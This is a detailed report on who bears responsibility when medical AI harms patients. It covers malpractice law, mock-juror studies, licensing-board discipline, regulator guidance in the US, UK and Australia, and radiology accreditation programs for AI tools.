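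## Legal liability of physicians and developers

Malpractice law compares a physician with a reasonably competent colleague, so the defense that a hospital followed standard practice is central. Patients can also sue the hospital and the company that built the software, neither of which is subject to professional discipline. American courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules.

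### What an injured patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four elements:

- Duty: the physician owed the patient care, as a radiologist does after agreeing to read a scan.
- Breach: the care fell below the standard of care.
- Causation: the breach led to the injury.
- Damages: the patient suffered a loss that money can compensate.

The patient has to show that each element of a malpractice claim is more likely than not, and nearly always needs a physician to testify as an expert on breach.

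Suppose a 58-year-old woman hits her head in a fall, and her CT scan shows a small bleed inside the skull. The hospital runs software that flags suspected bleeds. The radiologist reports the scan as normal, and she goes home. The bleed grows overnight and leaves her unable to speak. In one version of the case, the AI flags the scan and the radiologist dismisses the bright spot as an artifact. In the other, the AI misses the bleed and the radiologist agrees that the scan is normal.

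Duty and damages are clear whether the AI flagged the scan or missed the bleed. The test for breach is also the same in both cases, namely whether a competent radiologist would have reported the bleed. The AI's output is only evidence. If the AI flagged the scan, the radiologist has to explain why they dismissed the warning, and might reply that many of the tool's flags are false. If the AI missed the bleed, the defense can suggest that the bleed was hard to see. But this does not excuse a careless reading, because the radiologist's job was to interpret the scan independently. Triage tools of this kind generally have FDA clearance to prioritize scans, not to make diagnoses.

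A patient with a clear case of breach can still lose if she cannot prove causation. Suppose a woman is left disabled after her treatment was delayed by a day. Of every 100 patients with her condition, 60 recover if treated the same day, but only 40 if treated a day later. Of the 60 who do not recover after late treatment, about 20 would have recovered with prompt treatment. The chance that the delay caused her disability is therefore about one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. Some states let patients claim for the lost chance of recovery, while others would give her nothing.

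Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care could also come to include the use of AI. If most emergency departments used an AI bleed detector and trials showed that it prevented missed bleeds, a patient could argue that a hospital without one was negligent.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

The two versions of the case closely match an experiment in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., NEJM AI, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist sued over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 of them and cancer for 682. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who answered no, which the researchers treated as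 siding with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

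The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right. In the brain bleed case, the gap between overruling a correct AI and agreeing with a wrong one was almost 23 percentage points. The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything. In the cancer case, the effects of mentioning error rates were small enough to be due to chance.

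These participants read a short description online, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate with each other. Real jurors also decide causation and damages, which the experiment did not cover. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Radiologists who fear lawsuits have a reason to go along with every AI flag, but doing so would be bad for patients, because each false flag could lead to an unnecessary follow-up scan or consultation. The lawsuits also involve a skewed sample of decisions, because nobody sues a radiologist for correctly ignoring a false alarm.

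A better precaution is for physicians to record why they overruled the tool in close cases, and for the hospital to keep figures on false alarms. The figures have to match the patient's setting, because false alarms are much more common among outpatients than in an emergency department. A single rate from the vendor's brochure could therefore mislead a jury in either direction. A judge would also have to admit the figures as evidence.

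An earlier experiment found a similar incentive to follow AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults scenarios in which AI advised a physician on a drug dose. Accepting advice to provide standard care reduced the physician's apparent liability, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care did not reduce it in the same way.

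Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports on a JAMA Health Forum brief that calls physicians' position "no-win" because they have to rely on opaque tools while remaining fully accountable for the results. This fairly describes a physician whose hospital requires a risk score that nobody on the ward can check, but it seems overstated for a radiologist, who can look at the scan.

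### Who else the patient could sue

| Claim | AI flags the bleed, radiologist dismisses it | AI misses the bleed, radiologist agrees | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the radiologist | Strong if experts say the bleed was visible | The same in law, but probably less persuasive to jurors | Proof that earlier treatment would have helped |
| Hospital's responsibility for the radiologist | As strong as the claim against the radiologist | The same | The radiologist may be an independent contractor |
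| Hospital's own negligence | Weak, unless it gave radiologists too little time | Better, if it never tested or monitored the tool | Few agreed standards for what hospitals must do |
| Defective product | Very weak, because the tool worked | Possible | Whether software is a product, the physician's role, federal law and proof of a defect |

A hospital is responsible for its employees' negligence, but many radiologists belong to separate groups that contract with it. A patient may still win a claim against the hospital if it led her to believe that the radiologist worked for it. Patients naturally believe this in an emergency department, where they do not choose who reads their scans.

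To show that the hospital itself was negligent, the patient's lawyers would look for evidence that it never tested the tool locally or failed to notice that a scanner upgrade had made the tool less accurate. The radiology societies' 2024 statement could help an expert explain what a careful hospital does. The hospital could reply that most departments don't regularly check their AI's accuracy either. Courts can find that a whole industry's custom is careless, but they seldom do so in medicine. Even then, the patient would have to show that a properly monitored tool would have flagged her scan and that the radiologist would have believed it.

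Developers are harder to hold liable than physicians. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof that it was careless, but courts have often treated software as a service or as information instead of a product. That may be changing. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts across the United States are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy.

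The learned intermediary doctrine is another obstacle. It usually requires the maker of a drug or device to warn the physician rather than the patient. A developer therefore has a good defense against a claim of inadequate warnings if it told radiologists that its tool misses some bleeds and that they must read every scan themselves.

Federal law preempts, or blocks, some state-law claims. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. But most imaging AI reaches the market through a lighter process, in which the FDA checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The court had held in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) that this process generally does not block such claims, so preemption offers AI developers limited protection.

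Proving the defect may be the hardest part. If the developer said that its tool catches 95% of bleeds, a single miss does not show that the tool performs worse than claimed. The patient would need evidence that the tool catches a smaller share on scans like hers, or that a safer design was available. The developer holds most of this evidence and may have replaced the model since the miss.

### Contracts that shift the risk to the buyer

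A hospital's contract with an AI developer can determine who pays an injured patient's damages, but it can't take away her right to sue, because she never signed it. Suppose a jury awards her $2 million and finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover its losses from lawsuits, the hospital may owe the whole $2 million. A contract might also limit what the hospital can recover from the developer to a year's license fees, perhaps $50,000.

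NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from a malpractice insurance program for nurses, advises buyers to use their bargaining power while developers are competing for customers. It recommends asking the developer for indemnification, proof of adequate insurance, help with monitoring, and a promise that disclaimers in its terms of use will not apply. Without insurance, indemnification is worth little from a start-up that one large verdict would bankrupt.

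NSO also suggests judging each tool by how likely it is to be wrong, whether anyone has a chance to catch the error, how much harm the error would cause, and how easily an injured patient could win compensation. An error by a bleed detector could cause serious harm, but a radiologist reads every scan and so has a chance to catch it. With an AI agent that acts without approval, there may be no chance to catch an error. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control these agents and be responsible for them.

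### What courts have decided

As of December 2026, no reported American appellate decision appears to have settled how physicians, hospitals and developers should divide liability for an error by a modern diagnostic AI tool. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) had to rely largely on cases about ordinary software. They searched more than 800 cases and found 51 that involved physical injuries.

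The closest precedent is probably Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023 and concerned a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is awkward for the AMA and the WMA, because the more firmly they reserve the final decision for physicians, the more easily a developer can argue that the physician caused the injury.

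Other courts have been more willing to let claims against software companies proceed. In Lowe v. Cerner (2022), a federal appeals court revived a suit over the design of a hospital ordering system. The patient's family alleged that the design kept the patient from getting the continuous oxygen monitoring a physician meant to order after surgery. The patient suffered brain damage. The software did not use AI, but the theory that a confusing design leads competent people into error would apply to many AI tools.

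The lack of decisions doesn't show that AI rarely injures patients, because malpractice cases take years, most end in settlements that are often confidential, and a patient who never learned that AI was involved has no reason to mention it in a complaint. For now, as Anderson told Tanner, providers in most states remain the liable party when they use an AI tool.

### The AMA's proposals

The AMA's position dates from H-480.939, its 2019 policy that liability should fall on whoever is "best positioned" to know an AI system's risks and to avert or mitigate harm. The policy applies this principle to three situations:

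- If someone requires the use of an AI system in a way that prevents others from reducing the risk, whoever issued the mandate should bear all applicable liability.
- Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, carry appropriate medical liability insurance, and reflect this in their agreements with users.
- Anyone who imposes or enforces a gag clause about a product's flaws assumes liability for the resulting harm.

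The principle resembles the idea in the economics of law that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. It works well for autonomous AI, where no physician has a chance to catch the error. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already obtained malpractice insurance, so at least one developer can evidently meet the demand.

The principle gives less guidance when several parties could have prevented the harm, as with the missed brain bleed. The AMA addressed that problem in an issue brief on October 29, 2026, which sets out how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues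 that physicians should not be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

In the brain bleed case, this would presumably make the radiologist responsible for reading the scan competently, the hospital for choosing and monitoring the tool, and the developer for the tool's accuracy and for describing its limits. A radiologist who carelessly dismissed a correct flag would remain liable. If the bleed was too subtle for a competent radiologist to see and the tool missed it because of an undisclosed weakness, the developer should pay damages.

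Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. This is a sensible priority because a contract that shifts liability costs back to the hospital can undo even a fair division of responsibility. It also removes much of the developer's financial reason to fix the product. However, the brief is not binding, so a hospital can cite it in negotiations, but the vendor can refuse.

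Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA called on Congress and the states to pass laws protecting physicians from liability when AI injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It says hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product. In one of the AMA's examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

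The case for protection is strong in that example and for employed physicians who have no say in which tools they use, but it depends heavily on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell radiologists to read every scan independently, a radiologist who only glances at scans the AI has cleared is not using it as intended and should get no protection. Broader protection would reward the superficial review that the physician-in-the-loop rule is supposed to prevent.

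Legislators might also pass only half of the proposal. If physicians gain immunity while developers can still point to a license that leaves the final decision to physicians, an injured patient may have nobody to sue. A safer law would protect the physician only if the patient has a workable claim against an insured developer or deployer. The WMA prefers liability shared in proportion to each party's role, which at least avoids leaving the patient with nothing.

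### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

A state attorney general can act against a developer even if no one has been injured, because consumer-protection laws prohibit misleading claims about products, whether or not the FDA regulates them. In September 2024 Texas used its Deceptive Trade Practices Act against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time.

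Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton's office said its investigation had found that the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The claim would have been difficult to support, because reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The result would also depend on what the company counted as "severe".

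Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. For five years, the settlement requires it to:

- explain what its advertised accuracy measures mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims
- avoid misleading statements about its products' accuracy, testing and training data
- tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses, along with the products' limitations and the kind of data behind them.

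These terms overlap considerably with the AMA's list of what developers should disclose, and they became enforceable against one company. Texas did not have to prove that the software had injured anyone, which is the step where a patient's lawsuit is most likely to fail.

The approach punishes misleading claims more than bad software, so a developer that promises little faces less risk. It doesn't compensate injured patients, and it depends on an attorney general deciding to act. The Federal Trade Commission has similar powers nationally, but the AMA noted in 2024 that the agency generally lacked the resources for this work.

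### The European Union's product liability directive

The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of the obstacles that American patients face. It defines software, including AI, as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without requiring proof of carelessness. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

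The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. If the woman with the missed bleed lived in France and presented a plausible claim, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the tool was defective. A court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that her claim is likely to be right. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It also remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce after the sale.

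She would not win automatically. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a bleed detector to catch every bleed. The directive leaves negligence by radiologists and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

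## Licensing boards and the discipline of physicians who use AI

A licensing board can end a physician's career, whereas expulsion from an association leaves the physician free to practice, and an insurer usually pays a malpractice award. A board can also act when no patient has been injured, for example over a false record that would not support a lawsuit. Each US state has at least one board. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), has written the main American guidance on how boards should treat AI.

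### The Federation's 2024 document

In April 2024, delegates from the state medical boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, a document from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). The FSMB can only advise, and each board decides what counts as misconduct under its own state's law. But according to JD Supra, a legal news site, the committee behind the document included members of nine boards, so the document probably indicates the approach many boards will take.

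The document starts from the view that boards regulate physicians, not tools. AI may change how physicians meet their duties, but the duties stay the same. The document then lists seven principles.

| Principle | Main requests |
|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and disclosure | Boards should require physicians to be open about their use of AI, and write clear guidelines on telling patients without creating needless paperwork |
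| 2. Education and understanding | The Federation and medical educators should find training for physicians, boards and patients |
| 3. Responsible use and accountability | Hospitals and insurers that choose tools should train physicians, share performance reports and review the tools regularly; developers should design tools that boards can audit |
| 4. Equity and access | All patients should have fair access to AI's benefits, and the Federation should work with others on biased algorithms |
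| 5. Privacy and data security | Developers should protect patients' data, and physicians should be able to explain how a tool uses it |
| 6. Oversight and regulation | Boards should keep the power to discipline physicians who misuse AI, and check how their state's law defines the practice of medicine |
| 7. Continual review | Boards should keep their guidelines up to date as AI changes |

Boards have no general authority over developers, insurers or hospitals, so the document's requests to these groups depend on goodwill. The rest of the document is about physicians, and it states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable "for any harms that occur".

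The next sentences soften that one, which on its own would make physicians answer for errors nobody could have caught. Under them, how far a board holds a physician accountable should depend on the risk and on how closely the tool's function resembles practicing medicine, so a tool that proposes a treatment deserves more scrutiny than one that books appointments. The document also refers repeatedly to the standard of care, under which a bad outcome does not by itself prove misconduct.

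### Giving reasons for following or rejecting AI

A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why. Following it without a reason may breach the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly.

A physician who rejects the AI's output is expected to write down the reason, while one who follows it need only be able to give a reason later. In either case, the chart should show how the physician used the output. Mock jurors already judge radiologists more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for agreeing with a wrong one, and extra paperwork for disagreement gives radiologists another reason to agree. A radiologist who dismisses a false flag could simply write "streak artifact, no bleed" in the report. Boards would do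 better to ask for the same brief note whether the physician follows or rejects the AI, at least when the decision is important.

FSMB also says that the reason for disagreeing with an AI should generally be that its advice would fall below the standard of care. This is too narrow, because a condition often has more than one acceptable treatment. If software recommends knee surgery and the patient prefers to try physiotherapy first, the physician has a good reason to depart from that advice even though it met the standard of care.

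The Federation would allow tools that are too complex for anyone to explain step by step, but it expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output and to show why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. Requiring physicians to justify their decision is sensible, but requiring them to interpret the tool's output invites guesswork, since a physician can say what a model was built to detect but usually not why it flagged a particular scan.

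The document goes further than the AMA on consent. It says physicians should obtain a patient's consent before using a tool in their care, because the tool may take in the patient's data. Yet its first principle recommends only that boards issue guidelines on disclosure. A board could therefore cite the document to support requiring either consent or just a notice in the waiting room.

### What boards have to work with

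The Federation warned boards against overreach and advised them to rely on established ethical principles rather than write rules for particular applications, because such rules would soon be out of date. This approach covers every new tool immediately, but it leaves physicians unsure how much checking is enough.

Some boards can apply laws specific to AI. Texas lets licensing agencies act against practitioners who repeatedly break its AI disclosure statute. Minnesota had no regulations on AI in health care in March 2026, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026), so its board would have to apply its general standards.

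More detailed advice may be coming. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group, set up in May, that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards on consent, documentation and physicians' duty of oversight. The group will place particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

### From complaint to sanction

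Procedures differ by state, but a contested case usually goes through five stages. None of the cases below involved AI.

1. **Complaint.** A patient, colleague, hospital or public agency reports the physician. In a case in the 2025 disciplinary reports of the North Carolina Medical Board, or NCMB (2025), another health care provider complained about a physician's prescribing. The state health department had also told the board that the physician was one of the state's top opioid prescribers.
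2. **Investigation.** The board collects records and asks the physician to respond. In North Carolina it obtained the charts of seven patients.
3. **Expert opinion.** An independent physician compares the care with the standard of care. The North Carolina expert found that the treatment of all seven patients fell short, and criticized notes that barely changed from one visit to the next.
4. **Hearing.** Many physicians settle by signing a consent order. If they don't, the board hears evidence much as a court would. In a case decided by the Maine medical board (2024), witnesses, including experts, testified under oath. The board decided which allegations were more likely than not to be true, and only then heard arguments about the penalty. Some states demand stronger proof.
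5. **Sanction.** The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Disciplinary and Other Board Actions* lists fines of $2,500, reprimands, suspensions and resignations in the spring of 2026. A board can also let a physician keep working under supervision. In June the same board suspended a physician for disruptive behavior but put the suspension on hold in exchange for five years' probation, including at least two years of monitoring at work, according to the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Medicine's *Massachusetts Board of Medicine Takes Disciplinary Action* (2026).

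### Example: a signed note with an invented finding

Suppose a 61-year-old patient sees a physician about breathlessness. They talk, but the physician never listens to the patient's chest. The AI scribe's draft includes "lungs clear, no ankle swelling", as notes about breathlessness often do, and the physician signs it without noticing the error. Three weeks later a hospital admits the patient with heart failure. The patient reads the note online and complains to the board that nobody examined them.

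The simplest charge is that the note describes an examination that did not take place. The Federation's document says that physicians must still check records that AI creates. Boards already discipline physicians for inadequate records, which were the basis for 6% of all boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

The second charge concerns the care. An expert would ask whether a competent physician would have examined a breathless patient's chest, and the answer is almost certainly yes. The software is irrelevant to that failure, though it made the consequences worse, because the next clinician to open the chart would have believed the lungs were clear.

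Dishonesty would be the most serious charge against a physician who signed a note containing an AI scribe's false entry. In Vermont, a urologist admitted recording presurgical examinations that never happened. The board found no evidence that patients were harmed, but it reprimanded the urologist, imposed a $7,000 fine and required at least two years' supervision if the urologist returned to practice, according to AP's *State board reprimands doctor for falsifying patient records*. Unlike the urologist, the physician with the AI scribe can say that the false entry was an oversight, but that defense amounts to admitting that they signed the note without reading it properly.

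A physician who blames an AI scribe for a false finding may also have trouble proving it. If the vendor has deleted the audio and the original draft, the board can't tell whether the software invented the finding or the physician typed it in. It is therefore in the physician's own interest to have the draft and edit history kept longer than the vendor might choose.

Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence* that one discussion group at a British workshop in February 2026 compared AI notes to dictation and thought they raised no really new problem. Doctors have long dictated notes for someone else to type, and have had to check and sign the result. The duty is the same with an AI scribe, but it is harder to meet. A typist mostly mishears words, which tends to produce obvious nonsense, while an AI scribe can add a complete and plausible sentence about something that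 never happened.

For one false note by a physician with a clean record, a board seems likely to issue a warning or reprimand and require a course on record-keeping, though it could go further because the patient was harmed. It would treat a pattern of false notes, or lying to the investigator, much more severely. Kennedys' *QCAT reinforces zero tolerance for dishonesty to regulators*, a law firm's review of two tribunal cases in Queensland, describes a doctor who worked without required supervision for about 440 days and forged a supervisor's signature on a report to the regulator. The tribunal suspended the doctor's registration for six months. Neither case involved AI, but Kennedys argues that forging such a document with AI would be no different from forging it by hand.

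### Cases involving AI so far

Web and news searches for action by US boards, and web searches for tribunal decisions in the UK and Australia, found no case of a regulator disciplining a doctor over the use of AI. The searches did not cover Canadian disciplinary decisions.

Disciplinary cases involving AI may exist under another name, because boards classify cases by the misconduct rather than the software involved. After a patient complained in 2022 about a North Carolina physician, the state medical board found inadequate documentation and "cloning of records", meaning text copied from one note to another, among other problems (NCMB, 2025). The published summary might have read much the same if AI had written the notes.

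British regulators have begun to receive complaints about alleged misuse of AI. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses the UK's doctors, received eight in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to the trade journal HSJ (2026). It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the initial screening and investigated the other two. By July 2026 it had closed one of those investigations and the other was still open. The nursing regulator had received five referrals, one of which led to a full investigation.

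These numbers are small compared with the 13,645 concerns about doctors that the GMC received in 2025, according to *Concerns about doctors submitted to GMC jumped by 25% last year* (Dean, 2026). About one in 1,700 was about AI. Yet *GMC study reveals doctors' views on the use of AI in medicine* (Digital Health, 2025) reports that in a survey of nearly 1,000 UK doctors published in October 2024, 29% had used AI in the previous year. Either AI seldom causes the kind of trouble people report to a regulator, or people seldom recognize when it does.

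The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), which works with national boards to register and regulate practitioners, has received complaints about AI in telehealth prescribing. According to Guardian Australia's *What we’re seeing is not telehealth*, there have been 550 notifications about telehealth consultations and prescribing since July 2020, 30% of them about inadequate patient assessment. It is unclear how many involved AI.

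Employers may deal with some misuse before any regulator hears of it. *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI* (Baird) describes a trainee family doctor in Australia who used an AI scribe without checking that the practice allowed it, then pasted draft referral letters that identified patients into ChatGPT to improve the wording. The practice discovered the use of ChatGPT only because the trainee asked for help after filing a letter in the wrong patient's record. It nearly ended the trainee's position, but its ban on AI was in the minutes of a meeting and nobody had told the trainee about it directly. They settled the dispute, and the practice later approved specific scribes. The trainee's honesty about the misfiled letter probably saved the job.

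### What the British and Australian regulators require

The GMC and Ahpra both present their guidance as an application of existing duties. *Is your clinic ready for AI?*, from the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), likewise says that AI tools do not change a physician's professional responsibilities. The British and Australian texts differ a good deal in detail, and the table compares the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* with the August 2024 version of Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*.

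| Subject | GMC | Ahpra |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Doctors answer for their decisions; whoever created, tested or updated the tool answers for that work | Practitioners answer for their care, even if the device regulator has approved the tool |
| Knowledge of the tool | Work within one's competence and keep up to date | At a minimum, read how the developer trained and tested the tool, what it is for and where not to use it |
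| Testing before use | No specific instruction | The user or organization should test that the tool is fit for its purpose |
| Patients | Discuss the technology, the other options, and any uncertainties and limitations | Tell patients about AI, and obtain informed consent if the tool needs their personal data, as scribes generally do |
| Faulty software | Doctors must report incidents that put someone at risk or could have done so | No specific instruction |

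The GMC's claim that it is applying old duties is largely accurate. The one visible change is that the 2024 edition of its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, expressly includes software and digital tools in the duty to report medical device incidents. The GMC describes this as a clarification, but it goes further than the AMA and the WMA, neither of which requires physicians to report AI incidents to a regulator.

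Ahpra's guidance also explains existing codes of conduct, but it gives doctors new work. Few would have inferred from a general duty of safe care that they had to read about a product's training data or make sure that someone had tested the product. Specific instructions help a tribunal, which can more easily establish whether a doctor read the product information than whether they used good judgment. But they can also require more than a doctor can do. Although a doctor working alone can check an AI scribe's notes against memory for a week, they can't test whether a diagnostic tool misses a rare cancer.

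Regulators at the British workshop broadly preferred to build on existing standards, though participants also wanted help applying them to particular tools. Smith and colleagues warn against "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The GMC already has some room to avoid this. When it decides whether to take a concern further, it considers how serious the concern is, what part the context played and how the doctor has responded, according to Clinical Services Journal's *New GMC guidance on handling of fitness to practise concerns*. The context includes the working environment, so a doctor whose employer imposed the tool and allowed no time to check it should be able to cite those conditions in their defence.

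The case then goes to two GMC case examiners, one medically qualified and one not. According to Keystone Law, they can send it to a tribunal only if there is a realistic prospect of proving both the facts and that the doctor's fitness to practice is impaired. A single failure to read an AI note would often not meet the second part of that test, particularly if the doctor had admitted the mistake and changed how they work.

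### Why complaints miss AI errors

Licensing boards learn about most problems through complaints, which depend on someone knowing that something went wrong. A breathless patient can tell that nobody listened to their chest, but a patient has no similar way to notice that software misread their scan. Many patients also never learn that AI was used in their care, even in states with disclosure laws.

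The chart may not help either, because a signed note usually looks the same whether a physician or a scribe wrote it. Reviewers can often spot copied notes by their repeated wording, as in both North Carolina cases, but AI can word each note differently, which removes that warning sign.

Sampling a few charts is also a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose an AI scribe invents a finding in one note out of 200 and the physician never notices. At 20 patients a day, a false finding enters the records every ten working days. An expert who reviewed seven of that physician's notes would have about a 3% chance (1 − 0.995⁷) of seeing a note with a false finding, and would then have to recognize the error.

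Some boards struggle with the complaints they already have. *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026) reports that Georgia's board can't keep up with its investigations or with overseeing doctors who have had several malpractice payouts. *AHPRA gears up for more notifications* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that concerns to the GMC rose by 25% in 2025, and that Ahpra's strategy to 2031 prepares for more notifications and lists AI among the trends shaping its work.

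A board doesn't have to rely on complaints alone. In the opioid case, the state health department tracked prescriptions and could see that one physician stood out. No agency appears to collect comparable figures on how often physicians change AI drafts or accept AI advice. FSMB hoped boards could use AI to shift from a "reactive to a proactive system". Its Office of AI Innovation, launched in 2025, is working on tools for sorting complaints, according to *Advancing Medical Regulation*. Faster sorting would help an overloaded board, but it won't uncover errors that nobody has reported. Hospitals can find those much more easily, because they can keep the AI's drafts and compare them with what their physicians signed.

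## Accreditation and monitoring of AI in hospitals and imaging departments

Hospitals and imaging departments hold most of the records that would reveal a failing AI tool. Accreditors, which review health care organizations against published standards, largely determine whether anyone checks that those records are used. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but many organizations need it to get paid. Medicare accepts accreditation by the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, as evidence that a hospital meets its conditions for payment, and it pays outpatient imaging centers for CT and MRI scans only if they are accredited.

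Hospitals have to monitor AI themselves partly because the FDA does little monitoring. The agency is unable to assess how models perform in the real world after it authorizes them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology (ACR) told a 2025 meeting that monitoring therefore falls to radiologists, as Utano and Hudnall report.

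### ARCH-AI, the College's recognition program

The ACR launched its program for imaging facilities, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), in June 2024. Under the American College of Radiology's *Site Attestation Information*, a site attests that it:

- has a governance group, with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, that sets policies for evaluating, accepting, monitoring and retiring tools
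- keeps an inventory of the tools in clinical use, with details such as version and deployment date
- has its cybersecurity or compliance team check each tool before it goes live
- records each tool's purpose and which scans it processes, and periodically asks whether it is still solving the problem
- has local experts assess each tool on local data before long-term use
- documents how it trains users, and gives them the developer's instructions
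- has a way to monitor its tools, and registers for Assess-AI, the College's monitoring registry.

A site that has built its own models without FDA clearance must attest to that as well.

The main weakness of ARCH-AI is that sites attest to their own compliance. The attestation document describes no inspection and sets no minimum accuracy for tools. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), two ACR staff members and a radiologist who helps lead the ACR's AI work, call the criteria "intentionally not prescriptive" in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*. The document also sets no penalty for sites that fall short. The College can help them close the gaps, and the worst likely outcome is that they go without a badge.

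Recognized sites sometimes describe the badge less modestly. Munich's university hospital, the first in the European Union to receive it, announced that the badge "confirms the safe and quality-assured use" of AI and establishes "binding standards" (LMU Klinikum's *LMU Radiology Receives First EU-Wide Certification for the Safe and Quality-Assured Use* (2026)). A patient reading this would probably assume that someone outside the hospital had tested its software.

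By the end of 2025, 29 organizations had joined ARCH-AI, according to the American College of Radiology's *Impact Report 2025* (2025). Many are large. At an earlier count, the program included 965 facilities from 22 health systems, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. The College's older accreditation programs cover more than 38,000 entities, so ARCH-AI reaches only a small part of the field, although the two counts use different units.

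### The practice parameter and formal accreditation

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and approved by the College's council in 2026, covers much the same ground as ARCH-AI in more detail. Under the parameter, departments should agree on acceptable performance before they test a tool. The governance group should include a radiologist, meet regularly and keep notes. Developers should notify customers before they deploy a new version. The College recommends extra oversight for generative AI and other tools that the FDA does not regulate.

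The parameter contradicts ARCH-AI on one point, because it excludes the clinical champion (the person who proposes a tool) from the governance group, whereas ARCH-AI includes one. The parameter's rule is better, since someone who wants a tool is poorly placed to judge it.

Departments may also track how often radiologists override the AI, to find tools that perform badly and people who need training. Licensing boards have no comparable figures. This tracking would probably satisfy the WMA's limits on data about clinicians if the radiologists knew about it and agreed, since its purpose is education and quality improvement.

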